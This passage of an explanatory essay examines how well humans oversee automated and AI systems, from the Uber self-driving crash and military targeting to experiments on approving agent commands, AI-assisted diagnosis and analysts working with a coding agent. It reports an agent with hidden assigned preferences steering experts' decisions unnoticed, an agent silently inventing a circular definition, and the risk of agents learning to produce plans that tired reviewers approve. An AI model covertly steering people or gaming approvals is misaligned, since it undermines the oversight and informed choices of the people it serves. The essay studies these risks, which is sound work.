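| About 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but does not classify her as a pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, then holds back from braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
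| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The car's software alternated between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each change erased the history of her movements, so the software never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid violent braking at false alarms and give the driver time to take over. If the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Bainbridge had argued that people need an alarm to notice rare events, but Vasquez's alarm came a fifth of a second before the collision.

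The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid hitting Herzberg.

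Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023). She wasn't watching the road in either account, but if her lawyers are right, she was looking at the company's own software, which would affect how much blame she deserves.

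The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision. The company banned drivers from using phones and had a camera pointed at each one, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. When they did look, they found violations, and in the eleven months to February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. Her record was clean, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

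Uber had removed other protections. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes. The company then gave both jobs to the driver so it could run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

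Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. According to the NTSB, automation research consistently finds that people are very bad at monitoring a system for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Each uneventful trip therefore made the next failure harder to catch. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

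### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over how it behaved. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

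One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. News reports emphasised the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbus planes, and that the manufacturer already knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the parts.

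Certification rules made the pilots' position worse. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover is the problem, the certified software has not failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. The same could happen in an office where a vendor promises only to make recommendations and leaves the decision to the reviewer.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. By contrast, the software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, came to light slowly. The technicians couldn't see the faults, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless, and the argument concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

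The aftermath in Tempe mostly fits the concept. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but charges against the driver were possible. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. The NTSB adopted its final report on the company's failings eight months later. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

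The part about limited control fits less well. Vasquez couldn't change the braking software or bring back her colleague, but she could have looked at the road, which would probably have saved Herzberg's life. Blaming her was reasonable, but treating her as the only safeguard that had failed was much less so, because Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly and then seldom checked how she did it.

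### Twenty seconds per target

Military targeting raises the same problem, with even higher stakes and much weaker evidence. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens a day, and adding nothing except a stamp of approval.

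According to these accounts, the 20 seconds were mainly for confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles. This check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. The officers said the army had examined a sample of several hundred targets, found about 90% correct, and then approved the system for wide use. If so, the army knew that roughly one target in ten was wrong and relied on a review that could find few of those errors.

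The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

The two sides disagree about what the system produced and how much officers relied on it. Their accounts of the quality of the reviews could both be partly true, since the military described what analysts are required to do and the officers described what they say they did. The reports included no approval logs that outsiders could use to check the 20-second figure. That figure may also cover only one stage, because the officers described later steps, such as locating the person and estimating how many civilians a strike would kill. Those steps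 could stop an attack, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal that the target was the wrong man.

American policy on autonomous weapons sets a more flexible standard than human approval of every target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify a level. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control but can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

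A ship's commander might therefore satisfy the directive by deciding when to activate a defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Nobody approves the individual shots, which come too fast for a person to assess, but the commander's decision whether to turn the system on has a large effect. That decision may be more valuable than a 20-second approval of each target.

The directive's weakness is that it mainly concerns what a weapon *allows* people to do. It calls for realistic testing, training and understandable controls, and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These measures create good conditions for judgment but don't guarantee it. The directive also covers weapon systems, and a program that only recommends targets to an officer may not count as one. If the officer then selects the target for an ordinary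 guided bomb, a human has formally made the choice, even if they looked only briefly.

### Finding out how people did the job

A completed checklist, two nurses' signatures, a driver on shift and an officer's approval all indicate that a required step took place. Safety depended on how people carried out that step. In the three civilian cases, observers learned this by standing in operating rooms and on hospital wards, and investigators by reviewing video from the car. Even these observations may overstate how carefully people normally work, since the nurses in Sydney knew that someone was following them and still hardly ever checked independently.

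Organizations can watch how people oversee their systems without waiting for a study or a fatal accident. Uber already had the videos that would have shown Vasquez looking away from the road. For the Israeli reviews, the public has only conflicting accounts from the officers and the military. Recordings of the approvals, if any exist, would be far better evidence than either account.

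## What do experiments show about how far reviewers shape what AI systems produce?

Video can show how attentively someone works, but not what they would have done if the machine had recommended something else. Researchers can find that out by setting the machine's output, as the "do" notation requires, and seeing whether people's decisions change with it. In three experiments published between August and November 2026, researchers varied what software testers, doctors and data analysts received from an AI system.

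### One dangerous command

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, is an *agent*, a program that carries out a task over many steps. It often needs to run commands on the user's computer. Most are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but some could delete work or send private data elsewhere. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user each command and waits for approval, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

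Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Reviewers A and B had the same approval rate, so we can learn little from the figure alone. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users click by reflex. But it also says most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too. Users reject the agent's plans far more often, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

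To test whether people would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

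Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

To interpret this catch rate, we need to know how often people refuse commands that are fine. Anthropic doesn't report that for the testers, but in ordinary use people refuse 3% of all commands. If the testers were similar, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as an ordinary one, so some of them were reading the commands. But in about six sessions out of seven, the result was the same as if a script had approved every command.

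Testers also refused less often as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The second figure is barely above the ordinary refusal rate, so by then testers were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. This fits Bainbridge's point that people can't watch for long when almost nothing happens. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Only testers who had answered 50 prompts could see a late one, and they may have been faster clickers from the start.

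The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, which could make them look more careless than they are. They lost nothing if an agent wrecked a practice folder, so some may have recognised the danger without caring. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline, though, because the stakes were just as low at the start of a session. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

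Anthropic reports that 62% of ordinary users have at some point either turned off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking for approval to run shell commands, the text instructions it uses to operate the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, so the human isn't present for the individual commands.

Anthropic used the experiment to justify a change to its product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have by default sent commands to an automated classifier instead of the user. In the same study, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic sells an agent that is more useful when it can work for hours without interruption, so it had a commercial interest in finding that human approval adds little.

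The experiment is still good evidence about reviews in which a person approves a long series of mostly harmless commands while trying to get something else done. It doesn't show how many people would miss the same command if they saw only two prompts a day. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Forty heart sounds

Approving commands interrupted the testers, but judging each case was the whole task for participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). Forty-eight participants in Germany listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. Schlicker and colleagues call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents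 (who practise under supervision), and 11 were experienced doctors.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they had edited its advice so that it got worse in steps over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, all the advice was wrong. The picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something had broken.

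The procedure as described never revealed the correct answers, so participants could detect the decline mainly by noticing that the AI disagreed more often with what they heard. The last column below estimates how often the AI would disagree with a hypothetical listener who is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| Block | Correct advice, out of 10 | Expected disagreements, out of 10 |
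|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.0 |

Such a listener could easily miss the change from the first block to the second, since two more disagreements in ten might be bad luck, but should find eight disagreements in ten hard to overlook.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants could answer correctly only by overriding it, and they caught 58% of its errors. In the first block, the AI made one error, and 81% accuracy means participants rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct advice, depending on how many of them caught that error. They rejected wrong advice much more often than correct advice, so they were not rubber-stamping, and they did better than most of the software testers.

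But the participants would have done better alone. Schlicker and colleagues could measure this because they had randomly assigned half of the participants to classify each sound and rate their confidence before seeing the advice. These participants could then listen again and revise their answer. The other half saw the advice before hearing the recording. In the group that judged first, the accuracy of the initial answers didn't change significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, final answers were less accurate than these initial answers.

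In the last block, participants who judged the case before seeing the AI's advice got only 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had expected judging first to help people resist bad advice. The AI's advice was wrong throughout that block, so first answers were correct only when they contradicted it. Final accuracy could therefore fall below initial accuracy only if people abandoned correct answers, and some did, even after recording their own judgment.

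It is safer to conclude that judging first didn't provide the expected protection than that it makes doctors worse. The two groups' responses to the AI's decline differed significantly overall (*p* = 0.037). But a simple test on the last block alone, using the published averages, gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, and each group had only 24 people.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported without a specific prompt that the AI had deteriorated, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Many participants must have overruled the AI repeatedly in the last block without concluding that it had failed. Someone on the loop has to recognise when a system is broken, which is a different task from correcting a wrong answer.

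In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell over the experiment, although their accuracy did not. Their confidence also dropped earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants trusted the AI over their own hearing because it was reported to be 96% accurate. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

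The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The wrong advice and the mismatched pictures appeared together in the last block, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Real doctors would have a patient in front of them and other information, though they would also have less time. Nearly half the sample had no professional experience, but adjusting for experience or for self-rated listening skill did not change the conclusions.

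### Fifty analysts and a coin

Both experiments depended on someone knowing the right answer. Much professional work involves choosing between several defensible options, where there is no error to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the calculations while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. The paper it summarizes, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026), tested whether the expert still makes those decisions.

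The researchers recruited 50 analysts who worked in *causal inference*, the part of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to expand or end it. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

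The analysts had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options from Anthropic's summary.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much each group changed over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare productivity levels and adjust for differences between farms |
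| Which farms to assess | Those that joined | The full membership |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each of the first four rows, but the choice could change the answer. For example, advice that persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser might raise the yield per hectare without changing the yield per dollar. Each decision could shift the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). That is enough to move an estimate across the board's threshold.

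For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option but to remain honest, not falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

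On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time.

### What the coin makes it possible to infer

Without the coin flip, a figure of 86% would be as uninformative as the agreement rate in an approval log, because most analysts and the agent might both prefer difference-in-differences for good statistical reasons. The coin flip is unrelated to an analyst's training, the data or the merits of the options, so if analysts choose yield per hectare much more often when the coin has made the agent favour it, the agent's preference must have caused the difference.

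Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore compared analysts' choices under the two outcomes of each coin flip. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

This number roughly measures how many decisions depended on the coin. In each decision, the analyst might choose the same option whatever the agent prefers, follow the agent's preference, or deliberately choose the opposite. The 72 points are the share of decisions in which the analyst follows the agent minus the share in which the analyst deliberately opposes it. If no analyst deliberately opposed the agent, the coin determined 72% of the decisions, and something else, such as the data or the analyst's own view, determined the other 28%. The agent would happen to favour the analyst's choice in half of that 28%, so they would agree in 72% + 14%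 = 86% of all decisions. If some did deliberately oppose it, fewer than 28% of the decisions were independent of the agent.

The method does not require a correct answer, so it is useful where Laux and Ruschemeier's objection applies. Researchers can show that the machine influenced an analyst's choice without establishing that the choice was wrong.

An analyst who was influenced by the agent may still have used their own judgment. They might have weighed the agent's argument for yield per hectare and accepted it because they found it sound, and might have done the same with the argument for the other measure if the coin had landed differently. Such an analyst would still have rejected a bad argument, as Reviewer D might reject a wrong recommendation. The experiment can't identify these analysts because the agent never argued for an indefensible option.

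The session records suggest that the analysts did less weighing than this charitable interpretation requires. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view yet. When an analyst had a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst changed sides 60% of the time. Disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did. Some of these analysts may have heard a better argument than their own, but the coin flip determined which argument they heard.

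### How the analysts explained themselves

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. People who accept an argument normally repeat it when asked for a reason, without saying where it came from. But an auditor reading these explanations would find relevant, specific reasons from a qualified person, and usually no sign that the agent had supplied them. Turner similarly concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI doesn't give a complete picture of its influence.

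According to KIberblick, analysts who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as the others, so confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups either.

### Why the final recommendation moved less

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a much smaller effect than the others. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it (*p* = 0.069). This result does not rule out a zero effect at the usual threshold of 0.05.

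The agent's preference had less room to affect the recommendation at this stage. The analyst already had an estimate and the board had given a threshold, so an estimate of 8% supported expanding the service whatever the agent preferred. The measurement was also less precise, because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, giving 50 observations instead of 200.

The agent had also already influenced the recommendation, because the estimate that limited its influence at the end depended on the four earlier decisions, and the agent's preferences had settled most of those. Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four earlier coin flips to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or ending the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence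 than the main result, but it suggests that an analyst could resist the agent's final advice and still reach a conclusion that coin flips had largely determined.

### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

The analysts may have been sensible to follow the agent. They knew their methods but were new to farming, and both options were acceptable for each analytical decision. Someone who has no preference between two good options loses nothing by taking the one a well-informed assistant suggests. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves proposals for much the same reason.

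The agent may also have improved the work. Of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited, 11 chose not to use it. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without the agent (about six of 11) and 6% of those done with it (about three of 50), according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

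The researchers did not randomly assign the 11 to work alone, so this comparison is much weaker than the coin flips. Analysts who decline to use an agent may differ from the others in skill, motivation or working style, any of which could affect speed and quality. The group is also very small. But the gap is large, and it would be odd to criticise the other 50 for accepting help without considering that it may have been good.

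The stronger objection is that other people may infer too much from the result. A board that receives a signed recommendation from a qualified analyst will probably assume that the analyst chose the methods for a reason. If the board asks a second analyst to confirm the recommendation and that analyst uses the same agent, the two may agree only because they got the same suggestions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The agent therefore has preferences in everyday use too, and they are the same for everyone.

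The experiment covered one task with synthetic data, and the researchers had told the agent to take sides, which may have made it more persuasive than usual. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the main effect is large enough that this matters little. Two of the paper's three authors work at Anthropic and the third was in its fellowship programme, but it is not obviously flattering to the company to find that customers defer to the product without acknowledging that they do.

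### Experts and novices

Neither research experience, education, nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's effect on the 50 analysts, IT之家 reports. But all of them had some training, so the study couldn't compare experts with complete beginners.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention from the participants, the agent invented a definition of leaving from the same data it then used to make predictions. The resulting model seemed more than 90% accurate, but it only reproduced the agent's own definition.

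Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted a circular one. Two experts and no novices recognised that their model was circular. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, directed the agent and scrutinised its output. They scored an average of 51% on questions about their own work, compared with 22% for novices.

Expertise helped participants understand the work only when they applied it. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and the experts who understood least had left most of the work to the agent. One of them handed the job to several subordinate agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Participants who understood their work well finished less of it. Their notebooks, which contained their code and results, were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the rest.

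The sample is small and comes from one company, and participants rated their own expertise, so Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. The short time limit probably worsened the conflict between finishing and understanding.

### Missing an error and accepting a frame

A reviewer can fail to shape a decision in two ways that are easy to confuse. The reviewer can miss an error, as most of the software testers did when they approved the dangerous command. The reviewer can also make every choice within a *frame* supplied by the machine, meaning its choice of question, measures and options. The 50 analysts mostly did this. They had few errors to miss, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

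A reviewer who can find mistakes in an analysis can't necessarily detect an agent's influence on it. Only about three of the 50 analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, so a colleague who checked them for mistakes would have approved nearly all of them. The colleague would also have had no reason to object to yield per hectare, which is a good measure. The researchers could see the agent's influence only because they had given other analysts an agent with the opposite preference.

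In the benefits office, a program might summarise each claim under income, savings and address. A caseworker who checked every figure against the file and corrected the wrong ones would have an excellent catch rate. But if the summary has no heading for illness, the caseworker may never ask whether a claimant missed a deadline because of a hospital stay. The hiring managers who chose carefully among the top-ranked candidates were in a similar position.

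A frame can also hide an error. In the employee study, the mistake was in the agent's definition of leaving, a part of the frame that the agent chose before there were any results to check. The code ran and the accuracy was high, so someone who checked only those things would have found nothing wrong.

The heart-sound experiment doesn't show whether thinking first helps people resist a particular framing of a problem. The researchers had fixed the question and both possible answers, so participants who judged first chose an answer but not an approach. An analyst who wrote down a plan before opening the agent would at least have considered which measure to use. That might not be enough, because analysts who had already taken a side gave it up more often than not when the agent disagreed.

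## Where in a process can people have real influence?

Earlier choices had largely settled the answer by the time the 50 analysts made their recommendations. People can also have this kind of early influence, and presence checks tend to miss it. In the benefits office, a presence check counts the caseworker who clicks "approve" but not the manager who set the score below which the program refuses claims, because the manager's name isn't on any of the letters.

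### During, after and in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three points at which someone outside an automatic process can correct it. *Synchronous* influence happens while a decision can still change, and *asynchronous* influence happens after it has taken effect. *Anticipatory* influence happens before the system runs, by limiting what it may do.

Suppose the benefits program scores 1,000 claims a month from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing the 200 that score below 40. The caseworker approves all 200 refusals without reading the claims. Forty of the refusals are wrong, 32 of them because the claimant missed a deadline while in hospital. The refusal letters wait in a queue until five o'clock, so someone could still stop them.

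**During the decision.** A supervisor has time to read one in five of the queued refusals. If the supervisor recognises every mistake in them, about eight claimants a month will get their money after all. The review counts as synchronous as long as it happens before the refusals take effect, so the office could hold the letters for a week and review them in a batch.

**After the decision.** An auditor samples 50 of last month's refusals, finds that ten were wrong, and notices that eight of those involved a hospital stay. The office adds a question about illness to the form, which could prevent about 32 wrong refusals a month. The change comes too late for last month's claimants. The office could reopen their cases, but that would be a new decision, and back pay wouldn't undo a month without money. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports a much larger audit of this kind, which searched five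 years of real decisions from a public employment system for disparities between demographic groups.

The manager can influence decisions in advance by lowering the cut-off from 40 to 35. If 60 of the 200 refused claims score between 35 and 39, the office will now pay them. If 15 of those 60 refusals were wrong, the manager has corrected 15 mistakes and made 45 new ones.

| Person | What they judge | Outcomes they change | Name in the approval log? |
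|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Nothing | None | On all 200 refusals |
| Supervisor | Individual claims | About 8 a month | Only if the log records stopped letters |
| Auditor | Patterns in past refusals | None last month, up to 32 a month in future | No |
| Manager | Where the cut-off should be | 60 a month, 45 of them for the worse | No |

According to Baum and Laux, only synchronous influence can change a single outcome, while the other two kinds change the process that produces outcomes. For example, a claimant who scores 37 gets paid only because the manager moved the cut-off, but moving it didn't let the manager respond to anything particular about that claimant. Everyone else with a score of 37 gets the same result, whatever is in their files, because nobody has exercised judgment about the individual claims.

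Any choice a programmer makes constrains what a system does later, so Baum and Laux have to distinguish anticipatory influence from ordinary design. They require that the person act on a live process, set limits for a particular use of the system, and be able to revise those limits after seeing how the system behaves. A manager who reconsiders the cut-off every quarter has anticipatory influence, unlike a contractor who set it years ago and can no longer change it.

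Some processes are too fast for anyone to intervene. A driver can't approve or veto emergency braking, but Baum and Laux point out that someone could adjust its sensitivity beforehand. In the benefits office, where there is time to read a file, the manager's influence is a poor substitute for the supervisor's.

### Rejected plans and rejected commands

People who supervise AI agents already do much of that work before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers configure the agent, suggest solutions and revise plans with it beforehand. Usage data from Anthropic suggests that users have more influence at this stage than when they approve single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

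Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, and a 39% rejection rate is hard to reconcile with reflexive approval. But people could reject more plans without scrutinising them more.

Plans may be wrong more often than commands, since most commands are routine. They are also more a matter of taste. A user who wants a program rewritten in small steps may reject a good plan to rewrite it all at once, but few people have a preferred way of listing the files in a folder. Users may also reject a plan just because it is a convenient way to add an instruction. Users who bother to look at a plan may also be more careful than average.

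Plans also bundle many choices together. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, whether they appear in a plan or in a permission prompt, and rejects any plan that contains at least one objectionable step. If the objections are independent, the user will reject a plan with 16 steps with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

Real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a user who was equally attentive to plans and commands could produce both of Anthropic's figures. To measure attention, someone would have to plant the same flaw in a plan and in a command. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands didn't test plans.

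Position in the process still matters under most of these explanations. If users reject plans because they want something different, the planning stage is where their preferences affect what the agent does. The figures are therefore decent evidence of where users have influence, but weaker evidence of where they are careful or right.

Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do, but experienced developers sometimes treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actions, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

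Checking everything doesn't work well either. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or to learn the system's weaknesses and look for points it had awarded unjustly. These impressions come from only four small workshops, but they suggest that reviewers want some say in what they check.

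*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes where to put those points as an unresolved problem, because too many prompts lead people to approve mechanically, and with too few, the prompt may arrive after an irreversible step.

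### Test the system first, or help the reviewer?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes moving the main safeguard to the decision to adopt an algorithm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that most research contradicts their assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms. The assumption also makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

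One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court ruled that judges may consider the score but may not let it determine a sentence. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green objects that a score has to change some sentences to improve them, so there is no reason to use one that changes none. The court relied on human discretion to make the program safe without deciding how much influence the program should have.

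Green's proposal would first require an agency to justify in writing any use of the algorithm. It would prohibit some uses however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, whether to use the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |
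| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | Only humans decide |

How much influence people can have in a benefits office depends on the task. Comparing an income with a fixed limit takes little discretion, but deciding whether an illness excuses a missed deadline takes a lot.

If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would first have to show that they could. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish its case and could go ahead only after public review and approval. Green's model for this is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

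Mitchell and colleagues want to make the job of overseeing AI agents feasible. They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to the oversight of agents ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

The proposed remedies include having people record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions so people can judge them together, and leaving routine checks to software. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They would also drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as Cigna's speed scorecards.

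Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. Better explanations and logs would help, but reading them takes attention that is already in short supply.

No one has tested the whole package, and evidence for some of its parts is mixed. Green also thinks having people decide first is promising, but the doctors who did so in the heart-sound experiment were no better at resisting bad advice. Users may also dislike interfaces that make them think harder, and companies have a reason to remove features users dislike.

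The two proposals are compatible, since an agency could adopt Mitchell and colleagues' measures and then have to prove, as Green demands, that its reviewers catch errors. The main disagreement is about what better review could achieve. Green expects some improvement but doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, because algorithms are usually adopted for tasks they do better than people. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and might make that system harder to oppose.

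Green's approach suits a benefits program that applies the same method to every claim, because an agency can test that method before anyone depends on it. It suits a general-purpose agent less well because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list all the sequences of actions such an agent might take. Testing beforehand therefore can't replace supervising the agent while it runs.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

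The same point counts against any influence people exert in advance. If the manager never thought of claimants in hospital, no cut-off will deal with them sensibly. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a system, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a consent screen before the work starts doesn't give them that power.

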